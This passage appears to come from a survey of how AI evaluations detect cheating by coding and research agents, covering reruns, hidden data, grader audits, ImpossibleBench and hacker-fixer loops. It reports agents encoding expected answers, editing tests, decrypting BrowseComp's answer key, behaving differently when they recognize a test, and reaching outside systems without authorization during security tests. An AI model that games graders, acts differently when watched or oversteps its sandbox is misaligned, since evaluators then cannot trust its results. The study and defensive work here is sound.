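A rerun can't detect copied code, so the researchers also searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero.

### Scripts that copy a stored table

Baek and Pradel (2026) found this kind of fake while building Artisan, the agent described in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*. Artisan writes scripts that regenerate tables from software engineering papers, using the code and data published with the papers. The grader runs each script in a fresh container and compares its output with the published table.

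One script copied a summary file that the authors had left among their data. In another case, the agent could see the expected table but was told not to put its text in the script, so it stored the table in encoded form and had the script decode it at runtime. Either script would produce the right numbers on any clean machine, however often the evaluator ran it.

Baek and Pradel now replace the digits in the expected table with question marks. They also use a language model as a second judge, which reads each script to check its method. With these safeguards, Artisan produced working scripts for 44 of 60 tables. The project also uncovered 20 errors in the papers or their published files.

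After a failed attempt, the grader still shows the agent which numbers were right, so an agent could find any one-digit number in at most ten tries. The second judge would have to catch a script built from these guesses. Contestants can similarly recover hidden labels from repeated leaderboard scores.

An evaluator could also expose copied tables by changing the data before the rerun, for example by deleting a random tenth of the rows. A real analysis should usually give slightly different numbers, while a copied table would stay the same. To check whether the new numbers are correct, the evaluator would need a trusted version of the analysis.

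### CORE-Bench grades the answer, not the code

In *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the agent reruns the published code of research papers. The benchmark has three tasks for each of 90 papers. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a file of basic instructions. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions such as what accuracy a model reached. It submits only the answers, so the evaluator has nothing from the agent to rerun.

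The researchers had already run each paper's code three times. Because some results vary between runs, the grader accepts any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

x̄ ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about x̄ ± 5s

If three runs gave accuracies of 80.1%, 80.4% and 80.7%, the grader would accept anything from 78.9% to 81.9%. The range is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of how much a result varies. But if all three runs agree exactly, the range shrinks to a single number. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary.

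That caused problems when agents improved. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78%, and its score rose to 95% after the benchmark's team corrected the grading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the question could be read in more than one way. The team also dropped a task whose dataset was no longer online.

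Grading only answers also made shortcuts possible. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the agents' logs and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder. After they fixed or removed these tasks, the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version, so the high scores did not depend on the shortcuts.

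Even a perfect score is weak evidence about papers in general, because Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they could run. In a 2022 challenge they reviewed, volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

### Rerun the work or audit the record?

Some research benchmarks from 2026 rerun the agent's work. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents build AI tools for biology. When time is up, the evaluator stops all the agent's processes so none can keep improving the tool. The tool then makes predictions on held-out data in a separate environment without a network connection, under an account that cannot read the answers. Before computing the score, the evaluator stops any leftover processes and compares digital fingerprints of the submitted files to check that they did not change during the test. This is stricter than PaperBench because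 the agent has never seen the right answers.

*rTaste* (2026) tests whether agents can choose good follow-up experiments. One model proposes the experiment, a second writes the code, and the evaluator runs that code's evaluation command on a fresh machine. An auditing model then checks the outcome for leaked data and hardcoded results. The auditing model is told that logs from the second model's earlier runs are not evaluation results.

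*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) audits the agent's original run instead of repeating it. Agents had up to 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor to reproduce each of 100 recent machine-learning papers. Claude Sonnet 5 traces every reported number back to the command that produced it, and can recompute a score from saved outputs. A number copied from the paper or written into the code as a constant reduces the whole score to zero. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. For papers without code, the best result was 15%.

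An audit avoids repeating days of computation, and it can catch a hardcoded constant that a rerun would print again. But the auditor depends on the record of the original run and cannot tell whether the code would work on another machine. *ReproBridge* (2026) makes the record harder to fake by using timestamps and file fingerprints to check that the inspected files are the ones the agent ran.

### Competitions that run the entry themselves

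In an ordinary Kaggle contest, entrants download the test examples and upload a file of predictions. In a code competition, they submit a notebook, a document containing runnable code. According to a Kaggle guide published by Packt, entrants see only a few sample test examples, and Kaggle swaps in the real ones after submission.

Many of these contests also cut off internet access during the run, so the notebook can't download answers, send the hidden examples to its author or pass them to a more powerful model elsewhere. The ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract visual puzzles, has used Kaggle in this way.

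None of this helps if an entrant already has the answers. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how this happened in a contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, in which teams had to predict from a pet's online profile how quickly it would find a home. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize. Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had finished sixth, was helping the site use the winning entries when he discovered that BestPetting's code contained answers to the test.

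The pets in the hidden test were real animals whose profiles had appeared on a public website. DataRobot, a machine-learning company, reports that the team collected the outcomes from that site. The team encoded them and hid them in functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". To avoid suspicion, the team had the code use a stored answer for only one pet in ten. Because the answers were part of the entry, Kaggle's rerun gave the same inflated score, and blocking the internet could not have prevented it.

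Minixhofer calculated that without the cheat the entry would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. Correcting a random tenth of the predictions should remove about a tenth of the error, which would raise a score of 0.43 to only about 0.48. Either the team used stored answers for more than a tenth of the predictions, or the entry did not score 0.912.

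Testing the entries on pets listed after the deadline would have exposed the cheat. Nobody could have collected those pets' outcomes in advance, so the entry would have had to rely on its real model, which would have scored about 0.43. Honest entries can also do worse on new examples, for instance if people's preferences change, but that would affect the other entries too. A winner that dropped about 100 places while the rest kept roughly the same order would have stood out. The organizers would have had to wait to see which pets found homes, but if most outcomes were known within a few months, they would still have discovered the cheat much sooner than nine months after awarding the prize.

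### A result can be reproducible and wrong

Rerunning an experiment on a clean machine can reproduce a result even if the experiment was flawed. Suppose a new training method has no real effect, but its score varies by random seed with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who tries 20 seeds and keeps the best will find an apparent gain of about 1.9 points on average. If the script fixes that seed, the gain will reappear on every clean machine. With new seeds, the average gain would be zero. *ResearchGym* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, lists selective reporting of seeds as a major violation in its audit instructions.

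The data can also contain the answer by accident. One dataset for predicting prostate cancer recorded whether the patient had had prostate surgery. A model trained on it predicted cancer very well in that dataset but was useless for new patients. Hidden examples from the same dataset would not have revealed the problem, because they would have recorded surgery too. The evaluator would have needed records from patients doctors had not yet diagnosed.

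### Which strategies a clean rerun catches

The table compares a rerun on data the agent already has with a rerun on hidden data, both on a clean machine without internet access.

| Strategy | Same data | Hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | Misses recalled code and recalled figures | Catches recalled answers if the examples are new; misses a recalled method |
| Hardcoded output | Misses a script that prints stored results | Catches it, unless the entrant obtained the hidden answers, as BestPetting did |
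| Reused result | Catches a file left behind on the agent's machine; misses one submitted with the code | Catches it if the new data require a different result |
| Looked-up answer | Misses copied code and copied figures | Blocks web searches during the rerun; misses answers or code collected earlier |
| Partial heuristic | Misses it | Catches it if the hidden data include cases where the rule fails |
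| Grader tampering | Undoes changes to the agent's own machine; misses an attack on the scoring code during the rerun | Same as for the same data |
| Test recognition | Misses it | Catches it only if the hidden data lack the cue that the program relies on |

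## When does rerunning fail honest work?

Rerunning fails honest work when the verdict depends on something other than whether the solution does the task. The usual causes are:

- The program should give random output, so two correct runs differ.
- The tests are flaky, which means they can pass and fail on the same code.
- A package that the program relies on has changed since the first run.
- The rerun has no network connection, and the program or its tests need one.
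- The rerun takes place on a machine with a slower processor or less memory.
- The variant demands something that the task never mentioned.

Flaky tests are common in ordinary software development. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects to them. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness often depends on the environment, so evaluators can't reliably find flaky tests by reading them.

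### Tests that demand more than the task

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, and its tests failed any solution without a function called get_annotation, a name the task did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task had not asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

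The 59.4% rate covers only the tasks the engineers looked at, all of which a strong model kept failing. The flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. This includes tasks whose tests are too weak, which let wrong solutions pass rather than make correct ones fail. Without those tasks, the share is about 23% according to OpenAI's AI-assisted review and 25% according to its engineers. A separate audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. These figures don't measure the share of correct solutions that fail, because a correct solution may happen to satisfy an unfair test.

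Repairing a benchmark can change scores a lot without changing the ranking much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed.

Evaluators also tend to assume at first that the model is wrong when the fault is in the grader. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 defects in their own graders for a benchmark of 23 software tasks. Twenty-four of the defects rejected correct work, and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially thought the model was wrong.

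### Rerunning accepted patches offline

Blocking the network to prevent cheating also stops honest programs from downloading packages. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (October 2026), Ding, Tong and colleagues tested how often this makes an honest solution fail. They used patches that SWE-bench Pro's official grader had already accepted, so "honest" here means accepted by those tests. Before collecting the data, they registered the hypothesis that the benchmark's offline option would reject at least 3% of these patches, but predicted that the results would not support it.

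Each patch ran three times under each of three conditions:

1. The researchers supplied every package the patch requested, to imitate the original grader's network access.
2. The patch had only the packages already in the benchmark's container.
3. The patch had those packages plus the ones it had requested.

A patch counted as lost if it passed every run under the first and third conditions, failed every run under the second, and left a network error in the log. To support the hypothesis, the loss rate had to reach 3%, with a lower confidence limit above 1% and losses on at least five tasks.

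The researchers drew 312 patches from 120 tasks, and 281 of them, written by seven models, were usable. They found no losses, so the hypothesis failed. But 222 of the 281 patches were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, where the three conditions were identical. Only the 59 patches in Go, from 25 tasks, could have shown an effect.

If the true loss rate is q and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no losses among 59 patches is (1 − q)^59. This falls to 5% when q is 4.95%, so 4.95% is the upper confidence limit. A true rate of 3% would still produce no losses about 17% of the time. Ruling it out would take 99 independent Go patches without a loss.

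The 31 excluded patches add to the uncertainty, because 11 of them had not passed consistently even with their packages supplied. If the offline option would have rejected all 11, the loss rate would be 3.9% after weighting for how the researchers drew the sample. The official grader may also have wrongly rejected some patches. Of 112 patches it had failed, nine passed every rerun under every condition, and the researchers did not establish why.

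A follow-up on 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive because its rules required the reference solution to pass every run with its packages supplied, and on one task that solution crashed in one of three runs. On two of the 59 usable tasks, an accepted patch failed one offline run. Both failures involved the same crash seen in the reference solution, so the lack of network access may not have caused them.

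### A grader built around one correct solution

An evaluator can keep the grader offline by storing the packages that the reference solution needs. A correct solution that uses a different package can then fail because the grader cannot find that package when it builds the project. The grader records the same failure as it would for a wrong answer.

Ding and colleagues reconstructed a store of this kind, modeled on one in a system for training coding agents. They tested it on 11 Go tasks, chosen because the reference solution changes the project's packages. The reference solution passed on all 11. But of the 15 accepted patches they could test, six failed every run, and all six passed once the researchers added the missing packages. On one task, patches from three models each added a package for comparing version numbers, in versions the store didn't have.

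The researchers picked these tasks to expose the problem, so six out of 15 is not an estimate of how often it happens elsewhere. The result does show that a grader can accept its reference solution every time and still reject other correct solutions. Training with such a grader penalizes a model for solving a task with different packages than the reference solution uses.

An honest patch can fail a rerun if the environment lacks the packages it needs. The evaluator can avoid this by supplying each patch's packages after submission, but must leave out later versions of the project under repair, because these may contain the published fix.

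### Different machines, different verdicts

Ding and colleagues' second hypothesis concerned the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent and compares the versions on SWE-bench Verified. They again predicted no change, this time in which version scored best or in the ranking of the full system and two reduced variants, despite unstable reruns or a shortage of processing power. They reran 1,929 recorded evaluations six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent verdicts, and neither ranking changed. However, the best version had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so the result provides little evidence about rankings when scores are close.

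Another 23 evaluations, or 1.2%, gave the same verdict in all six reruns but disagreed with the original record. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the offline rerun could not do. Seven followed a correction to the list of required tests. The other seven, all attempts at one Django task, passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 on a second. The researchers could not identify the cause. An evaluator who accepted these patches on the first machine and rechecked them on the second would have failed all seven, although the code was the same.

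Computing resources matter more when an agent has to do the whole task again. According to ZenML's account of tests at Anthropic, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours per task, a limit that leading models rarely reach. Speed tests are especially sensitive to hardware. *Performance-Optimisation Benchmarks Are Unreliable* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes an audit that replayed official solutions to 740 speed tasks on four types of cloud machine and cited measurement noise as one reason not to trust the rankings.

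### How large a drop is more than noise?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures how much agents' scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. The researchers tested six agents, combining three open models with two scaffolds (software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Each agent attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. An agent's scores could differ by up to 6 points between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points.

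Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, partly because small rounding differences can change which token a model picks. In two such runs on a Django task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. An unchanged agent will therefore show a gap of more than 4 points in about one comparison out of 20. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, that gap would be about 9 points.

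By this standard, the drops of 6 to 11 points that Chen and colleagues saw when they applied all their disguises to SWE-bench Verified are probably real. The drops of 1 to 3 points from rewriting nearby code could be noise (assuming one run per version and similar variation). An evaluator needs nine runs on the original tasks and nine on the altered ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2 points, and 36 of each for a drop of 1 point. Even a real drop may occur because the altered tasks are harder, rather than because the model cheated on the originals.

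Requiring an agent to repeat its successes can reject a lot of honest work. One agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts. If an evaluator accepted a success only after four more successes on the same task, this agent would lose more than half of its passes through inconsistency alone.

### Programs whose correct output is random

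StochasticGrade compares samples of outputs instead of single answers when a program should produce random output. It uses either a known formula or 1,000 simulated samples from the reference solution to decide how large a difference between samples chance could explain.

Kim and colleagues tested this on student programs from four assignments in an introductory course at Stanford. With the permitted false rejection rate set to 1%, the grader rejected between 0.2% and 1.4% of correct programs. How many incorrect programs it caught depended heavily on how it measured distance. The table gives the share it caught in two assignments. One asked for random waiting times, and the other asked for circles with random radii, excluding any radius above 150.

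| Measure of distance | Waiting times | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| Difference in average and spread | 81.8% | 99.2% |
| Anderson-Darling (how well the two samples mix when sorted together) | 100% | 51.5% |
| Wasserstein (how far values must move to turn one distribution into the other) | 84.0% | 98.6% |

The Anderson-Darling measure detected programs that made every waiting time just 0.001 too long. It did badly on the circles because a radius above 150 occurs only about three times in 10,000, but such a radius can be enormous and so has a large effect on the spread. An evaluator who expects both kinds of error could use two measures and allot half of the permitted false rejection rate to each.

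StochasticGrade can reject a badly wrong program early, but it accepts a program only after drawing the full sample of up to 409,600 outputs. A program that takes one second per run would need almost five days to produce that many, so the method is impractical for slow programs such as those that train AI models.

### What reruns cost

Rerunning an artifact usually takes much less compute than rerunning the agent. Ding and colleagues' 5,997 runs on SWE-bench Pro took 94 hours of container time, or just under a minute each. The agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* averaged about 426,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, the 18 full runs needed to detect a 2-point drop would use about 3.8 billion tokens.

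Checking that tasks are fair takes skilled labor. For the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks. An evaluator who writes new variants has to check each one too, unless a program can generate the variants and their correct answers.

Later repairs can also make old scores obsolete. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how much work an update requires. Every agent has to run again if the task or the agent's environment changes, but if only the grader changes, regrading the stored artifacts is enough.

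### Comparing systems that face different draws

If each system faces different variants, one may score higher because it drew easier ones. This effect can be small when each draw contains many similar questions. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, tested eight models on 20 independent draws and found no significant differences between draws. But on AndroidWorld, the same agent's scores ranged from 26% to 33% across three seeds.

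Giving all systems the same secret draws removes this source of luck. The evaluator then compares the systems within each draw, a method that *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) calls paired seed evaluation. If two systems' scores have the same standard deviation σ across draws and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

With separate draws, the correlation between the systems' scores, ρ, is zero. If shared draws raise ρ to 0.8, the evaluator needs only a fifth as many draws for the same precision. Sharing gives no advantage if different variants are difficult for each system and their scores are uncorrelated.

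Flags are an exception. Each agent still needs its own flag, and the comparison stays fair because one random string is as hard to guess as another.

The evaluator should record the seeds and publish them after the last system has finished, so that others can repeat the test. A system submitted later needs new draws, and an exact comparison requires rerunning the earlier systems on those draws too. All systems should also run on comparable machines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), for example, runs every entry on cloud hardware of equal cost.

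### Testing the grader first

Before grading any system, the evaluator should check that the reference solution passes every variant and that an empty submission fails every variant. On SWE-bench Pro, 113 of the 120 tasks that Ding and colleagues tested passed this check offline. One of the others was a Go task whose reference solution failed every offline run because it could not download its packages.

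A few runs can miss a flaky test. A reference solution that crashes 5% of the time has an 86% chance of getting through three runs without a crash. Ding and colleagues suggest running the reference solution enough times before the experiment to screen out unstable tasks. They also recommend running other accepted solutions, which would have exposed the fault in the package store.

Linking each test to a stated requirement also helps. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, does this for 1,032 of its 1,114 tests. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed a test, 819 failed at least one linked test. A developer who disputes such a failure can check whether the task stated the requirement.

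For numerical tasks, Liu and colleagues add a check in which they solve each case by the prescribed method and measure the result's accuracy. This exposed four error limits that the prescribed method could not meet. They also work out some expected answers by hand, because a reference solution will always agree with answers it generated.

Finally, they look for failed submissions that agree with each other. In one accounting task, the grader rejected identical currency figures from three models because the reference solution had used a scale factor that the task never defined. But agreement doesn't always mean the reference solution is wrong. In another case, four submissions gave the same area for a shape whose outline crossed itself, and the reference solution was right. The evaluator's software had repaired the outline before calculating the expected area, but not when grading.

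## Which cheats survive a rerun, and what catches them?

A cheat survives a rerun if it works under every condition the evaluator might choose. A rerun gives new evidence only when it changes something that would affect the cheat's result. New inputs catch a hardcoded table of answers, but not a program that finds the grader's stored answer for each input. Adding more reruns doesn't help either, because a program that is right on every input the evaluator draws passes them all.

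Some cheats survive every rerun because the grader can't check whether the agent did what the task requires. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that an ordinary deletion leaves the container in the same observable state. Using a different file in every rerun wouldn't show the evaluator which method the agent had used.

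Four kinds of cheat tend to survive:

- a lookup that the agent or its program repeats in every run
- tampering that makes the grader accept any output
- recognition of the test, if every variant contains the same giveaway
- a partial heuristic that is wrong only on inputs the evaluator never draws

An evaluator can expose a cheat that survives a rerun only by changing what the cheat relies on or by disabling what an honest solution relies on, as ghost replay does with graphics kernels.

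### When the submission is a fact

A rerun can't reveal copying when the submission is a fact, such as a person's name, because the name is the same whether the agent found it through research or copied it from an answer key. Asking the question again doesn't help if the agent can still reach the answer key.

This happened on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model suspected that it was facing a benchmark question and went through the benchmarks it knew until it identified the right one. BrowseComp's answers were online in encrypted form, which kept them out of ordinary search results, but the code containing the key was online too. According to The Decoder, the model's web tool could not open the encrypted file, so the model found another copy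 and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It did this on two questions.

A test of web research needs network access, so Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran the affected questions. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that 11 answers from a team of agents had come from unintended solutions, a count that includes ordinary leaks as well as decryption. On the rerun, the agents still answered eight of the 11 questions correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The system card for Sonnet 4.6 reports that five of 11 were still correct.

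This kind of rerun removes the known leaks that the cheat depends on, so it can show whether the agent can answer without them, though another leak may remain. The three lost answers are harder to interpret, because an agent that gets 87% of questions right would miss one or two out of 11 by chance, and these questions may have been harder than average.

Blocking pages also means finding every new copy of the answers. Anthropic concluded that protecting an evaluation is a continuing contest with the models it tests. Evaluators could instead write the source documents themselves, put them in a private search index and change the facts for each run. An old answer key would then be wrong, but the test would no longer measure research on the open web.

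### When every variant looks like a test

The best-known case of test recognition involves Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that switched the pollution controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

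Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Randomizing the speed schedule in the laboratory might not have exposed it. The software also used the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, so it could have detected the test under any schedule.

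In AI evaluations, new inputs will expose a program that recognizes one particular input, but not one that recognizes the name of a folder that appears in every variant.

A model can also recognize a test while it is working, before it has produced anything to run. In October 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* reported that a model in training had searched a project's history and public websites for finished answers, and had worked out that it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The company then tightened its sandboxes. It thinks similar patterns in the training data might explain the behavior.

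Noticing a sandbox matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that newer models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one sentence in one environment.

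*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research, describes an effect in the same direction. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it. If a model cheats less when it notices a test, its scores contain fewer false passes, which helps in measuring its skill, but the test understates how often the model will cheat in real use.

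It is unclear how large this effect is in general. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

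Varying the conditions helps if some variants lack the giveaway. An evaluator who suspects a particular giveaway can run the same task with and without it, as peralice did. Realistic details also help, because inconsistent data and tool responses can give a test away, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns. But if every variant shares a giveaway that nobody has noticed, the results will agree and may all be misleading. The closest equivalent to the road measurements is a review of the model's work on real jobs, where the right answer is often unknown.

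### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Evaluators can't use ordinary scores to tell whether a defense works, because they don't know which passes are false. They need cases whose correct verdict they already know.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such cases for *ImpossibleBench* from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench's contest problems. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. One version has a single wrong expected value, and the other has two tests that contradict each other, for example by requiring f(2) to equal both 4 and 5. They told agents to follow the description and to stop and report faulty tests. An honest agent should therefore fail, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the original fix and an empty submission. They had no standard solutions for checking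 the 103 contest problems.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including programs that counted how many times the grader had called them and changed their answer on a later call.

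Zhong and colleagues also used the tasks to compare defenses:

| Defense | Effect on cheating | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero | Agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Stopped successful edits | Special cases and altered comparisons still worked |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on contest problems | It fell only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench |
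| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Even here, a pass isn't conclusive proof of cheating. When the tests were hidden, few programs passed, and most of those seemed to accommodate unexpected tests in a general way.

Instructions not to cheat are the easiest of these defenses to implement and probably the least dependable. In the Cybench experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, eight of the 22 models still passed tasks by cheating under the most severe warning, and for four models, a warning increased cheating in some cases.

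ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025, so its cheating rates are out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Some of that improvement could come from models recognizing that they are being tested, since a contradictory test is an obvious trap.

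### Feeding the grader wrong answers

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders by generating answers known to be wrong and counting how many the grader accepts. An evaluator can do this before training or testing begins, because no model has to cheat first.

Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders with common mistakes, such as taking the first number in a response as the final answer. These graders accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter graders accepted none of the same cases, but Ray designed the wrong answers and the strict graders around the same list of mistakes, which makes that result less impressive.

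The step-by-step repairs are more useful. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced false passes from 100 out of 120 to 28, and reading numbers more strictly removed the rest. For code, the grader initially accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it checked the program's return value instead of its printed text, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

Ray also tried existing tools. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both tools accepted all 40 correct answers, so the SymPy checker's lower acceptance rate (40% of all answers, compared with 50%) comes entirely from rejecting those ten wrong answers, though Ray presents it as a drawback of strictness. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls only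 because it could not read any of them, so this result doesn't show how well it checks their contents.

Fuzzing can also show whether tests are broad enough to catch partial heuristics. The evaluator writes a few programs that are right on common inputs and wrong on rare ones, then checks that the grader rejects them. In one of Ray's experiments, a grader with only visible tests accepted all 16 wrong programs, including some that failed only in unusual cases. A grader with hidden tests rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct programs. This check still depends on someone thinking of the heuristic that a model will later use.

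### Attack and repair in a loop

A hacker-fixer loop also uses AI agents to find the cheats. Zhong, Segal and colleagues first measured how common the weaknesses were. They told three leading models to look for ways to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them, and didn't show the models the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure doesn't measure how often they cheat unprompted.

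The loop then works as follows:

1. A hacker agent tries to pass the task without doing it.
2. A fixer agent changes the grader to reject that cheat.
3. A solver agent attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change.
4. The hacker tries again, until it finds nothing new or the budget runs out.

Tasks with similar graders share their repairs. The hacker can also read the grader's code, which makes it a more capable attacker than an agent under evaluation. In one case, a hacker with this access got a reported speedup of 93,862× by slowing down the reference solution instead of writing a faster program. Agents that could not see the code did not find this cheat in any of 49 attempts.

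The researchers used a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both the hacker and the fixer, and tested the results against stronger attackers. The KernelBench figures come from one task, because all the tasks in that group use the same grader.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeed | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks succeed | 61% | 0% |
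| KernelBench: known attacks succeed | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeed | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: known attacks succeed | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts pass | 76% | 65% |

The first two rows are each based on zero successes in 49 attempts, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The loop did less well on Terminal-Bench, where the tasks have less in common, and it also caused more honest solutions to fail there. On a task about debugging a statistical model, the new grader rejected solutions that added a standard correction because their intermediate values no longer matched the reference.

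This problem was worse on KernelBench. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver agent with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a standard way of loading custom kernels that the reference never uses, and the final grader rejected every honest submission. The 0% figures in the table come from a version in which the fixer had relaxed the excessive checks. It accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude's, and no attacks succeeded.

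### What each defense misses

The table matches the surviving cheats to the defenses that work best against them.

| Cheat | Defense | What the defense misses |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up answers online | No network access | Answers recalled from training or supplied with the software |
| Looking up answers on the machine | Removal of answer files | Copies the evaluator doesn't know about |
| Grader tampering | A grader the submission cannot reach | Mistakes in the grader's own rules |
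| Test recognition | Removal of the giveaway; review of real work | Giveaways nobody has noticed |
| Heuristic that fits every draw | Wider inputs; review of the code | Errors that neither the inputs nor the reviewer reveals |
| Fact copied from an answer key | Transcript audit | Copying that leaves no clear trace, or that the auditor excuses |

Network access is hard to restrict partially. Hamin and Edelman describe SWE-bench runs in which CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages. OpenAI's o3 installed a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the fix in that version's code.

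Complete isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. This is a reason to record network traffic even when there should be none.

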